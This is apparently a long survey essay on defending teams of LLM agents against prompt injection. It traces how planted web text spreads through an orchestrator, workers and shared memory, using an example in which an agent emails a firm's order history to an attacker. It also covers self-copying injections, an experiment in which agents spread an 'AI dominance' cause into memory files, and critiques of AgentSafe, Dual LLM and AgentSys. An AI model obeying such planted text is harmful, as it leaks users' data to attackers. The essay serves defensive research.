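# Isolation and Information Layering as Defences Against Injected Content in Teams of LLM Agents

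## How injected text reaches and spreads through a team of agents

An LLM agent is a program that runs a large language model (LLM) in a loop. The model reads a task and writes a request to use a tool, such as a web browser or an email account. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing its next request. Everything the model can read at one step is its context, which serves as the agent's working memory. Many agents also have long-term memory, which consists of notes they write during one job and look up during another, perhaps weeks later.

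An agent team (usually called a "multi-agent system" in the research literature) is a group of agents that divide a task and exchange messages or share memory. A typical team has an orchestrator, which splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results, and workers, which each carry out one part and report back. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of such teams, defines a team as a system with at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another, even if one model runs all of them.

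Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, such as web pages, incoming mail and shared files. An attacker can plant text in these sources to change what an agent does or believes. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection, and the planted text is injected content. In a team, injected content can spread beyond the agent that first read it, because agents pass on what they read. Isolation and information layering are two ways to restrict that spread. Isolation keeps contexts, memory stores or permissions separate, so that content in one cannot directly reach another. Information layering assigns agents and data to ordered levels and lets information flow between levels only in specified directions. Both are designed on the assumption that some agent will eventually be fooled by planted text, and both are meant to limit the consequences.

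### Instructions and data in one stream

An LLM receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any web page a tool has just fetched as text in one context. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes LLMs' vulnerability to injected text to their lack of a formal way to distinguish instructions from data. Most software keeps the two apart. A well-written database program, for example, sends the query separately from the customer's name, so a database command entered as a name does no harm.

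Developers mark the parts of a model's input and train the model to give the system prompt more weight than a web page. The trained model usually does so, but not always. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that OpenAI expects some attacks on browser agents to persist.

### One planted page, followed through a team

Suppose a firm runs a team of three agents. The orchestrator can message its workers and read and write a shared long-term memory. The research worker has a web browser. The office worker can open the firm's files and send email. A purchasing clerk asks the orchestrator to find the cheapest of several glove suppliers and send that supplier a request for a quotation. An attacker has planted text on one of the suppliers' web pages, intended to make the firm email its order history to an outside address.

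The research worker opens the page, and the browser returns everything on it, including the planted text. This is the first crossing, *from tool output to context*. Nothing has gone wrong yet, because this worker's job is to read untrusted pages.

The worker then writes a summary for the orchestrator and includes the planted text or its gist. This is the crossing *from context to message*. Text that a stranger wrote on a page now appears as the worker's own finding about how this supplier likes to receive enquiries. Yang and colleagues point out that a summary can drop the origin of a piece of information even when every exchange is valid, and that a later decision may depend on that origin. The summary may also contain nothing that looks like a command, only a supplier's contact details, so a filter that searches for commands would miss the planted text.

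The orchestrator reads the summary into its context (the crossing *from message to another context*) and trusts it because it comes from one of its own workers. It then writes an assignment for the office worker, so the text goes through the message crossings a second time. The office worker attaches the order history and sends the mail. Neither worker could have done the damage alone, because the office worker never opened the web page and the research worker, which did, has no access to the files.

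Last, the orchestrator saves a note about the supplier to shared memory, which moves the attacker's text *from context to memory*. A month later, another clerk orders gloves and the orchestrator looks up the note, which brings the text back into a context without any agent reading a web page. Taking the page down would not help by then. Researchers call it memory poisoning when an attacker targets the memory from the outset. In this example the attacker changed only two values, an address and an attachment, but planted text can also hijack the orchestrator's control flow by changing which agents it calls and in what order.

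*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a similar sequence of events in a team of six agents that analyses financial documents. A compliance agent takes in a tainted tool response and issues an approval it should have withheld, and the orchestrator passes the approval on without a second check. Paul and Nandy tried 50 attack texts on each of 14 routes into the team. Injection succeeded in 43% of attempts through tool outputs and 31% through messages between agents. The team ran on three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The rates are best read as upper estimates for older models, because Paul and Nandy reworked texts that failed at first and reported the highest rate among the three models for each route.

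They also report that cryptographic signatures on messages, together with a record of who contributed to each one, cut the 31% to 2.8%, which is a surprisingly large effect. They attribute this to injected instructions being unable to forge a signature. But the glove example requires no forgery, because the research worker is the genuine sender of its summary and would correctly sign it with the planted text included.

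### Text that copies itself

In the glove example, the planted text spreads because agents happen to repeat it. An attacker can also include instructions to repeat the text. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) demonstrated this early on, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are now dated. One agent read an email, PDF or web page containing a self-copying injection, and a chain of further agents (strategist, summariser, editor, writer) worked on its output. When all agents saw the complete message history, self-copying raised the success rate of scams, malware links and manipulated content by about 14% with GPT-4o and by 209% with GPT-3.5. For data theft, which needs several agents to cooperate, self-copying became a hindrance as the chain grew.

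When each agent saw only part of the history, the self-copying attack succeeded about 20% less often. With partial histories, the text spreads only if every agent in the chain passes it on. If each agent does so independently with probability *p*, the probability that the text gets through *n* hand-offs is *pⁿ*. For five hand-offs, that is 59% when *p* = 0.9 and 3% when *p* = 0.5. When agents see the complete history, the text can still spread if one agent ignores it, because the next agent can read the original. The spread therefore depends on how much history agents share, as well as on the team's topology, which is the arrangement of which agents can send information to which others.

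Newer models resist the spread of injected text better, though unevenly. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had six coding agents work on a shared project and gave one of them a system prompt that committed it to a cause and to spreading it. This agent could only send messages. The others could also write files, including a memory file that survives when the context is wiped, and an agent counted as infected only if its memory file ended up plainly advocating the cause. The cause of AI dominance over humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless causes spread more easily, and a team of Haiku 4.5 agents ended up planning a project for whales. A short warning in the system prompt stopped nearly all of the spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues call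 the risk "real but currently limited". That seems fair, but they planted the cause in a system prompt, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a web page would get an agent to adopt a cause in the first place.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates assistants that share no memory and cannot message one another. They are connected only by the files their users exchange. An attack still reached 60–80% of the agents in larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, in chains of up to eight hops. The main variant, however, works only where assistants may send files to an outside service that the attacker runs. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its automated system for finding attacks, had found self-copying injections. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) adds that the company saw no effect outside simulated tool calls. *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS,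 2026) reports that the vulnerable models were GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 and that the channels were email, files and Slack.

### Measuring attacks and defences

Researchers mostly report three rates. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it, and attacked utility is the same share while an attack is present. The attack success rate means little without the other two, because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero. Weak models can look safe for a similar reason. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and they suspect that weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection had worked.

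Their benchmark, AgentDojo, has become a common yardstick for defences. It consists of four simulated settings, each with its own user tasks and attacker goals:

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, cloud files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

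Each pair is one injection case. The benchmark places the attacker's text where a third party could realistically have written it, such as in the body of an email the agent must read for the user's task. Fixed code then checks the simulated accounts to see, for example, whether an email was sent or money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use an LLM as judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too. Benign utility is measured on the 97 tasks and attacked utility on the 629 cases. A case counts towards attacked utility only if the agent solves the user's task without any side effect the attacker wanted, so an agent that books the right hotel but also leaks the guest's address gets no credit. Researchers can add tasks, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations, so two papers' AgentDojo scores may rest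 on different cases.

AgentDojo can test a team of agents, since it accepts any system that takes a user's request and a set of tools, but its score doesn't show which route the injected text took. Its test cases also don't extend to later jobs, when a saved note might cause harm. To show that the team itself matters, Yang and colleagues want experimenters to repeat the attack with the link between the agents removed. If the attack works equally well without the link, the failure lies in a single agent rather than in the team.

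An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack but is not robust. A low success rate against a fixed list of attack texts is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust.

### Five boundaries

In their July 2026 survey, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues sort the research by where isolation first fails, distinguishing five boundaries.

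| Boundary | What should hold | In the glove example |
|---|---|---|
| User–agent | A user's text remains a request and does not override the developer's rules | Intact: the clerk is honest |
| Agent–tool | Tools add to what an agent can do without steering its decisions | Intact, but a tampered price-lookup service would break it |
| Agent–execution | The system can check or block a decision before it has effects | The office worker's email goes out unchecked |
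| Agent–agent | A message remains a limited contribution and not a command | The orchestrator acts on the summary without verifying it |
| System–environment | Web pages, documents and stored notes remain observations | The planted text gains authority it should not have |

In the definition behind the table, every interface between two components has a contract that specifies the trust, authority, capability and state it admits. A transfer violates isolation only when it exceeds that contract, so crossing an interface is not unsafe in itself. Jing and colleagues call the earliest violated interface in a chain of transfers the primary boundary and treat every later violation as propagation. By this rule, the glove attack is a system–environment failure that propagates to the agent–agent and agent–execution boundaries. The breach occurs when a stranger's text starts to count as a trusted instruction,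 not when the browser delivers the page.

The scheme is useful for locating a first failure but less so for memory, which has no boundary of its own. Jing and colleagues place stored notes partly under the system–environment boundary and, where agents share them, partly under the agent–agent boundary. They also judge that attacks by users and through web pages have fairly mature benchmarks, while isolation between agents and recovery from corrupted memory have had much less systematic study.

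### Structure, training and detection

A structural defence limits what information can reach each agent and where the agent can send it. The firm might keep page text out of the orchestrator's context, or let the office worker write only to addresses on an approved list. Model training makes the model less likely to comply with injected text, without changing the team's layout. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red's attacks and reports a sixfold drop in failures on its hardest benchmark of direct injection, where the attack arrives as user input. The software developer Simon Willison recounts a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts by email failed to extract a secret from an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, though the challenge tested only one agent, and its prompt expressly warned it about such emails. A detector separately inspects text or a proposed action and blocks what looks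 suspicious. *StepGuard* (2026), for example, tests a guard model placed before the agent's tool calls. Training and detection both lower the odds of a successful attack, but an attacker with enough attempts can search for a text that gets through. A structural rule holds for every text, provided that ordinary software enforces it and it covers the route the attacker takes, but it also blocks messages to an honest supplier whose address is not on the list.

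## Security levels for agents, messages and memory

A firm could write separate structural rules for outgoing mail, the shared memory and so on, but such rules are weak because programs copy data. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) gives the standard example. Tom lets Dick read a private file but wants to keep it from Harry. Dick opens the file in a text editor that Harry wrote, and the editor secretly saves a copy where Harry can read it. Nobody has broken a permission, because Tom's permissions cover only the original file. Such a program is called a Trojan horse. An LLM office worker does much the same as the editor when it reads the order history with full permission and then attaches it to an email because of planted text.

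In the 1970s, researchers working largely on military computers devised the rules behind information layering. These rules apply to information rather than to particular files, so they also cover any copies.

### Denning's lattice

Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gave these rules a general form. Her model has objects that hold information (files, program variables, even users), processes that move it, and a set of security classes. Every object belongs to a class. A flow relation, written A → B, means that information in class A may flow into class B. Information flows from one object to another whenever the first affects the value of the second, so paraphrasing counts as a flow, just as copying does.

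The model also needs a class for anything that a process computes from several inputs. Denning writes ⊕ for the operator that combines classes. If a process computes a value from objects a₁, …, aₙ and stores it in b, security requires

class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b).

Denning shows that, under assumptions she defends as harmless or necessary, the classes form a lattice, a partial order in which any two classes have a lowest class above both (their join) and a highest class below both. Her argument is mostly about consistency. If A → B and B → C, then A → C must hold, since otherwise a program could do in two steps what the rules forbid in one. The class A ⊕ B has to be the join of A and B for similar reasons. A sequence of operations is therefore secure if each operation is. An agent team that met Denning's conditions could check each message as it was sent, without having to predict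 where its contents might end up.

The classes do not have to be ranked in a single order from lowest to highest. In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and each class is a set of these categories. Combined medical and financial information may flow only into an object marked for both.

This model is hard to apply to LLMs because anything in an LLM's context may have affected the message it writes, whereas in a program that computes c = a + b, the code shows which inputs affected the result. The only cautious label for an LLM's message is therefore the join of the labels of everything in the context. An orchestrator that has read one confidential file would then have to label all its later messages confidential, even those that reveal nothing from the file.

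Denning also distinguishes explicit flows, where a process transfers information directly, from implicit ones. If b starts out nonzero, the statement "if a = 0 then set b to 0" creates an implicit flow, because anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was 0, even if the assignment never ran. Similarly, the glove firm's orchestrator might call the office worker only if a supplier's page lists a price below some limit. Whoever wrote the page then decides whether the office worker runs, even though no text from the page reaches it. A defence that tracks only data flow would miss this influence on control flow.

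### Secrecy moves up and integrity moves down

Bell and LaPadula, working at the MITRE Corporation in the early 1970s, wrote the best-known rules for confidentiality. Let λ(x) be the secrecy level of x. In Sandhu's simplified version, there are two rules:

- A program *s* may read an object *o* only if λ(*s*) ≥ λ(*o*).
- A program *s* may write to an object *o* only if λ(*s*) ≤ λ(*o*).

The reading rule is what most people expect of secrecy levels, but it is the writing rule that stops Harry's editor from passing him a copy of Tom's file. If the file is secret and Harry has no clearance, the editor can read it only while running at the secret level, and at that level it can save its copy only where Harry cannot read it. Sandhu explains that the writing rule applies to programs and not to people. A cleared officer may write an unclassified letter because the organisation trusts the officer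 to leave the secrets out, whereas a program might contain a Trojan horse. An LLM agent that reads strangers' text should be treated as a program, even when its job resembles the officer's.

Suppose the glove firm treats web pages and outside addresses as public and its own files as confidential. The office worker reads confidential files, so it cannot send mail outside. This keeps the order history inside the firm, but it also blocks the request for a quotation. Sandhu's officer would get round this by logging in again at a lower level. The firm could likewise start a second office worker, without access to the files, to send the request. But that worker's instructions would also have to come from an agent that had read nothing confidential.

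The secrecy rules do not stop planted text from reaching a confidential orchestrator, because they allow the public research worker to send messages up to it. Sandhu notes that such rules also let an unclassified program overwrite a secret file, and that some systems therefore let programs write only at their own level.

Biba proposed the counterpart for integrity. Let ω(x) be the integrity level of x, with trusted material at the top. Under the version he called strict integrity, the inequalities turn round:

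- A program *s* may read an object *o* only if ω(*s*) ≤ ω(*o*).
- A program *s* may write to an object *o* only if ω(*s*) ≥ ω(*o*).

Web pages have low integrity, so the research worker that reads them must also have low integrity and cannot write to a high-integrity orchestrator. This keeps the attack from spreading past the research worker, but it also prevents the team from finishing the job, because the worker cannot send the orchestrator the glove prices from those pages.

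If one number stands for both an agent's clearance and its trustworthiness, strictly applying the rules for both prevents any information from moving between levels, as Sandhu points out. To read an object, an agent needs a number at least as high as the object's under the clearance rules and no higher under the trustworthiness rules, so the two numbers must be equal. The same is true for writing.

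Two separate labels are more useful. Information may then flow from *x* to *y* only if λ(*x*) ≤ λ(*y*) and ω(*x*) ≥ ω(*y*). Sandhu reports that several operating systems, databases and network products for the military used this scheme. With two levels on each scale, there are four classes:

| Class | Example in the glove firm | Can receive from | Can send to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, trusted | List of approved suppliers | Its own class | Every class |
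| Confidential, trusted | Order history, office worker | Its own class; public, trusted | Its own class; confidential, untrusted |
| Public, untrusted | Supplier's web page, research worker | Its own class; public, trusted | Its own class; confidential, untrusted |
| Confidential, untrusted | An agent comparing web prices with past orders | Every class | Its own class |

The web page and the order history still cannot flow into each other's classes, but the second label allows an agent to read both safely. That agent can check whether a supplier's price is lower than last year's. A planted instruction can do little harm there because the agent can send its results only to others in its own class, although someone eventually has to act on the comparison.

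Biba also described a more permissive policy, the low-water mark, which lets a program read low-integrity data but then lowers the program's own level to match. A single such read can leave a program unable to modify the files it needs until it is restarted. This was a serious nuisance for 1970s software. It may matter less for LLM agents, which are easy to restart with an empty context, but a restart only helps if the agent doesn't reload the same text from long-term memory.

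*Integrity*, a set of lecture notes from Purdue University, describes another difference between integrity and secrecy. A program can leak only secrets it has read, but it can produce bad information even if everything it has read is correct. Integrity rules therefore assume some trust in the program itself. For example, an LLM that invents a price contaminates the orchestrator's data without an attacker's help, and no rule about what the LLM may read would prevent this.

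### Endorsement

A team that follows strict integrity to the letter cannot buy gloves from a supplier it found on the web. It needs endorsement, which is a deliberate exception that lets checked low-trust data pass into a higher-trust part of the system. (The corresponding exception for secrecy, which would let the request for a quotation out, is usually called declassification.)

Suppose an ordinary program filters what the research worker sends to the orchestrator. It keeps a supplier's name if the name is on the approved list, keeps the price if it is a number within a plausible range, and discards everything else. A dishonest supplier can still lie about its price and perhaps win the order, but it cannot supply an email address or suggest an attachment, because the program would discard both. The firm might instead ask an LLM to read the whole report and pass it on if it looks harmless.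 This is also endorsement, but text the attacker has placed in the report can try to persuade the LLM to approve it.

Exceptions of this sort have existed as long as the rules. Sandhu describes a scheme by Lipner that combined secrecy and integrity labels for ordinary business computing. Lipner used nine of the 192 possible labels and still had to let one group of programs, System Control, write in the forbidden direction. Sandhu remarks that such relaxations appear necessary for the application. Anyone assessing a layered design therefore needs to know where its exceptions are and what performs the check at each one.

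### How AgentSafe sorts messages

In *AgentSafe*, Mao, Meng and colleagues (2025) put labels on whole agents and the messages they exchange, rather than on single tool calls or memory entries. They say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to apply layering and isolation to teams of LLM agents. Their framework has two components: ThreatSieve, which controls whether a message may pass from one agent to another, and HierarCache, which determines where in the receiver's memory it is stored.

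ThreatSieve begins with levels. Writing ℓ(v) for the permission level of agent v, it lets agent i send to agent j only if A(i, j) = 1, where

A(i, j) = 1 if ℓ(i) ≥ ℓ(j), and 0 otherwise.

It then checks identity, starting by taking the sender's identity from a field in the message. An LLM extracts every identity that appears in the text, and a further function M tests each one against the field, returning 1 if it is authentic. The message passes only if the product of these results is 1, so a single failure rejects it. This should catch clumsy impersonation, but it depends on an LLM reading the attacker's text correctly. A messaging system that has a record of which agent opened the connection could identify the sender without reading the message.

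HierarCache divides each agent's memory into one store per security level, plus a junk store. A message *m* with level ℓ goes into the store for that level if

ℓ(sender) ≥ ℓ and D(*m*) = 1,

and into the junk store otherwise. D is a detection function. It compares the message with a library of *n* criteria, each a description in ordinary language, using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning:

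D(*m*) = 1 if Sim(*m*, cᵢ) > θ for every criterion c₁, …, cₙ, and 0 otherwise.

Here θ is a threshold fixed in advance. Although the formula is precise, the judgement it makes is loose, because a message can resemble a criterion without satisfying it. For example, a message asking about a colleague's private affairs closely resembles a criterion that forbids such questions. Mao and colleagues offer cosine similarity and Euclidean distance as examples of Sim. Cosine similarity rises as two texts become more alike, but Euclidean distance falls, so with Euclidean distance the formula as written would accept only messages that are far from the criteria.

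Finally, an LLM periodically reviews the stored messages and moves any that it judges false into the junk store. The LLM's prompt includes the criteria and the junk store's current contents, so it reads the text that the filter rejected. This seems risky if any of that text contains instructions.

### The sender rule and the secrecy condition

Under Mao and colleagues' secrecy condition, an agent v may access information of level i if and only if ℓ(v) ≥ i. This is Bell and LaPadula's reading rule, and the question is whether the sender rule enforces it.

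The sender rule and HierarCache's level check do not enforce the secrecy condition. For example, suppose a manager at level 3 holds a level-3 salary record and a clerk is at level 1. The sender rule lets the manager write to the clerk, because 3 ≥ 1. HierarCache then compares the message's level with the sender's, and the message passes because 3 ≥ 3. If it also passes the similarity filter, the salary record goes into the level-3 store of the clerk's memory, even though the secrecy condition denies that information to anyone below level 3. Neither comparison checks the clerk's clearance against the message's level. The sender rule also stops the clerk from sending the manager anything, which the secrecy condition does not require.

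The sender rule runs in Biba's direction, allowing messages only from higher levels to equal or lower ones. This would make sense as an integrity rule, since it would keep a low-trust web reader from writing to an orchestrator above it. But the levels in AgentSafe represent clearance to see private information, so the framework comes close to using one scale for two purposes. The rule also makes ordinary teamwork difficult. An orchestrator can assign work only to agents at or below its level and receive replies only from agents at or above it, so two agents must share a level to exchange messages in both directions.

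The algorithm in the paper's appendix doesn't fix this, because it never compares the message's level with the receiver's clearance. In each round, it goes through the pairs of agents, compares their levels, runs D on the message, and then stores the message or sends it to junk.

A formula elsewhere in the appendix does make that comparison. It lets a stored item *s* pass from agent i to agent j only if i has authority to communicate with j on the task and

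ℓ(*s*) ≤ ℓmax(j),

where ℓmax(j) is the highest level that j may access. This is the right test, and it would stop the salary record. If the software applies it together with the sender rule, the combination satisfies the secrecy condition for stored items and is merely stricter than necessary. Mao and colleagues don't include the test in their algorithm, though. It also covers items that an agent passes on from memory, while LLM agents mostly write new text. By Denning's reasoning, new text should get the join of the classes of everything that influenced it. The formulas in AgentSafe take the level of a message as given.

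A deeper problem is that the formulas give each agent a single number, ℓ(v), which cannot capture the relationships in the data. Mao and colleagues test the framework on simulated people whose information falls into four categories: family, friend, colleague and stranger. One invented character, Nathaniel Carter, has his mother's health problems in the family category and his love of hiking in the stranger category. What another agent may learn about him depends on its relationship to him, and the same agent can be one person's sister and a stranger to someone else.

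Permission to tell is also not transitive here. Nathaniel may tell a friend that he is seeing someone new, and the friend may talk to her own friends, some of whom are strangers to Nathaniel. Each conversation is permitted, but the news can reach people who shouldn't have it. Denning's guarantee that secure steps add up to a secure sequence depends on transitivity, so it doesn't hold here. Her model, in which records carry marks such as "medical" or "financial", suggests a repair. Each fact could carry its own mark, such as "Nathaniel, friends only", which would stay with it when somebody repeats it.

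### Results with six agents and an attacker

The main experiments put six ordinary agents and one attacker in conversation for 5 to 50 turns. Mao and colleagues made two datasets for them. RIOH (Relationship and Information of Human) covers everyday social life, with the four categories just described. WCEI (Whole Company Employee Information) covers a workplace, with separate information for managers, close colleagues, colleagues and external partners.

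The evaluation used four attacks. In topology-based information gathering, the attacker asks one agent about another agent's private affairs. In authorisation mix-up, the attacker puts harmless and sensitive topics in the same message to try to confuse the access check. Information interference floods an agent's memory with false or irrelevant material, and identity manipulation gradually leads an agent to mistake the attacker for someone it trusts. The defence rate is the share of attacks that the agents withstand.

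| Dataset and attack | With AgentSafe, turn 5 | With AgentSafe, turn 50 | Without, turn 5 | Without, turn 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIOH: information gathering | 80.67% | 55.20% | 34.24% | 27.85% |
| RIOH: authorisation mix-up | 85.93% | 82.50% | 50.32% | 55.00% |
| RIOH: information interference | 96.88% | 88.51% | 26.88% | 14.38% |
| RIOH: identity manipulation | 77.48% | 45.83% | 30.91% | 23.13% |
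| WCEI: information gathering | 81.08% | 59.51% | 25.51% | 21.66% |
| WCEI: authorisation mix-up | 88.25% | 82.50% | 52.52% | 45.99% |
| WCEI: information interference | 87.62% | 59.36% | 29.56% | 18.13% |
| WCEI: identity manipulation | 71.72% | 43.75% | 23.52% | 21.25% |

AgentSafe beats the undefended team in every row, usually by a wide margin. The paper's abstract claims defence rates above 80%, which holds for six of the eight rows at turn 5 and for three at turn 50. By then, more than half of the identity attacks succeed on both datasets. The figures vary considerably between checkpoints (information interference on WCEI drops from 73.05% at turn 45 to 59.36% at turn 50), and the table has no error bars, so any single value is weak evidence. Still, defence against information gathering and identity manipulation clearly weakens over time.

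If the software refused to deliver information to agents without clearance, the fiftieth turn would be no more dangerous than the fifth. One would expect protection to decline if it depended on models and similarity scores that can become less reliable over a long conversation.

In experiments that remove one component at a time, the full system has a defence rate of 0.55 against topology-based attacks at turn 50, compared with 0.44 for ThreatSieve alone, 0.33 for HierarCache alone and 0.24 for the undefended team. Against memory-based attacks, the rates are 0.88 for the full system, 0.75 for HierarCache alone, 0.38 for ThreatSieve alone and 0.14 for no defence, so most of the protection for memory comes from HierarCache. In a separate test, leaving out the periodic review lowered the defence rate by only 5 to 12 percentage points over the first 30 turns.

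That leaves the similarity filter and the comparison of levels, which Mao and colleagues don't test separately. I would guess that the filter provides most of the protection, since a sender with an adequate level can still send a flood of false statements. The full-system figures in this memory test also closely track the information-interference results on RIOH, so the test probably provides little evidence about identity manipulation, where AgentSafe performs worst.

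### Similarity scores, models and missing tasks

Many of the other results are similarities between texts. With Llama 3.2, the cosine similarity between an agent's output and the private information was 0.44 with AgentSafe and 0.56 without it after five rounds of topology-based attack. With GPT-4o-mini, the values were 0.42 and 0.59 after several rounds. Lower is better, but it is unclear how much better. A long, bland reply that includes one salary figure may have a low similarity to the personnel file and still reveal what the attacker wanted, while a refusal that repeats the question may have a fairly high one.

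Mao and colleagues used the same measure to compare communication topologies, arranging teams of 4 to 10 agents in a chain, a ring, a binary tree or a complete graph, where every agent is linked to every other. On a scale of 0 to 100, similarity to the private information ranged from 32.66 to 47.82 with AgentSafe and from 44.11 to 77.67 without it. Similarity was lower with AgentSafe in all 28 comparisons, by between 2.36 points (a ring of four agents) and 37.74 points (a chain of five). In a complete graph of seven agents, the difference was only 3.30 points.

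For memory-based attacks, high similarity is good because it means the agent still produces what it would have produced without the attack. AgentSafe kept similarity at 0.65 to 0.75 after ten rounds, while undefended teams ended at around 0.4. This is among the more encouraging results, since it shows agents retaining correct information under attack. The evidence that the framework scales is harder to interpret. It relies on a derived ratio, the cosine similarity rate, which stays between 0.68 and 0.85 for both kinds of attack as the number of agents grows. By the paper's own evaluation criteria, a successful defence should lower this ratio under topology-based attacks and raise it under memory-based ones, so the same stable range can hardly indicate success against both.

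Mao and colleagues posted the paper in March 2025 and revised it that July. They used Llama 3.2, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, all from 2024 or earlier, and don't specify in the main results table which model produced the results. Newer models might refuse more of the attacker's questions unaided, which would raise the undefended figures, but they might also make better identity checkers and reviewers. The published numbers don't show which effect would be larger.

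The most serious gap in the evaluation is that the main experiments don't report benign utility (how well the agents do ordinary work) or how many legitimate messages ended up in the junk store. A filter that junked everything would score well against information gathering and reduce the number of tokens, the units of text that models process. AgentSafe cut token use by 60% under topology-based attacks and by 75% under memory-based ones. Mao and colleagues present this as a gain in efficiency, which it may be if the discarded messages were useless, but the same reduction would appear if the filter had thrown away half of what the agents needed. In the paper's worked example, Alice tries to get William to talk about Michael's part in a dispute at work. The system moves her question to junk, and William claims not to know. That is the right result because Alice is the attacker, but the same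 response would frustrate a manager trying to settle the dispute.

Alice, the attacker in these experiments, also differs from the glove supplier in being a team member who sends its own messages. In the glove firm, an honest worker passes on the planted text, so ThreatSieve's identity check wouldn't catch it, and HierarCache would have to flag a supplier's contact details as suspicious. None of the four attacks is adaptive, and testing one tuned to the criteria and threshold in D seems an obvious next experiment.

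No independent test of AgentSafe appears to have been published. Jing and colleagues list it in their survey as a defence at the agent–agent boundary but do not test it, and they suggest that work of this kind may prove more durable than filtering prompts. This is plausible for memory partitions that ordinary software enforces, but AgentSafe is an uncertain example because much of its protection comes from a filter. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that they used simulated data in controlled environments, and that security boundaries may be less clearly marked in real settings. A more informative test would run the team on ordinary tasks with the level checks alone, then add the similarity filter and the reviewing model one at a time.

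## Keeping tool output out of the main agent's context

AgentSafe tries to reject harmful messages, so its protection depends heavily on how well its filter judges text that an attacker wrote. In another approach, the agent that makes the decisions never reads untrusted text. A separate model reads it and returns only a limited amount of information to that agent.

### The Dual LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed an early design of this kind. It uses two models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged LLM takes the user's request and decides which tools to use. The quarantined LLM reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but it has no tools, so it can do little with any instructions it finds. The controller runs the tools and passes data between the two models.

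Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged LLM instructs the controller to fetch the email, store it under a name such as VAR1, and then get a summary of VAR1. The controller inserts the email's text into the quarantined LLM's prompt, stores the answer as VAR2, and reports to the privileged LLM only that a summary exists. The privileged LLM then instructs the controller to display VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the user. Like the email, the summary is kept out of the privileged LLM's context because it may repeat planted text.

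Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined LLM sorts a text into one of several fixed categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it on. This check is endorsement by ordinary software, like the glove firm's filter for supplier names and prices.

Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets text through to the privileged LLM would waste the whole effort. Planted text can also still reach the user and might persuade them to copy private data to an outside site. In the glove firm there would be a further problem. The privileged LLM might ask for the supplier's contact address as VAR3 and tell the controller to send the request for a quotation there. If the address is the attacker's, the privileged LLM cannot notice, because it never sees the address. (CaMeL, a later design from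 Google DeepMind, adds rules about where such values may go.)

The pattern also rules out tasks that require the agent to make decisions based on the content of untrusted text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that repairs software. If the agent cannot see any of the bug report, it has to guess which of perhaps thousands of files contains the fault.

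### One tool call in AgentSys

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSys*, let the deciding agent receive information from untrusted sources, but only in a form it has requested in advance. Their main agent corresponds to the glove firm's orchestrator. With every tool call, it must declare which fields it wants back and what type of value each should contain. Wen and colleagues call this declaration the intent. A call therefore has three parts,

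call(*t*, *x*, *I*),

where *t* is the tool, *x* its arguments and *I* the intent. The main agent writes the intent before the tool runs, so nothing on a web page can persuade it to ask for more fields from that page.

In the glove job, the orchestrator would open a supplier's page with an intent such as this:

`{"supplier": string, "price_per_box": number, "quote_email": string}`

The browser returns the page with the planted text in it. AgentSys then starts a new worker and gives it the page, the intent and a short trace of the tool calls so far. The worker does not receive the clerk's request or the orchestrator's conversation. If the worker performs as intended, it returns a name, a price and an address. AgentSys adds only these three fields to the orchestrator's context and discards the worker's context, including the page.

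Unlike Willison's quarantined LLM, this worker can use tools, which it may need if, for instance, the supplier keeps its prices in a separate document. Each further tool result goes to a nested worker with its own context. But the planted text might also get the worker to look up the order history and email it to the attacker. AgentSys therefore uses another LLM, the validator, to allow or deny workers' tool calls. The validator receives the clerk's original request, the trace and the proposed call, but not the web page. Here it should detect that emailing the order history to a stranger is not part of the price comparison and request for a quotation that the clerk asked for.

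If the validator denies the call, a sanitizer (also an LLM) deletes passages of the page that look like instructions. The worker then starts again on the cleaned page with the same intent. Each retry counts against a fixed budget, and when that runs out, the orchestrator receives a standard error object. The sanitizer receives only the page, so it cannot take into account which information the worker needs.

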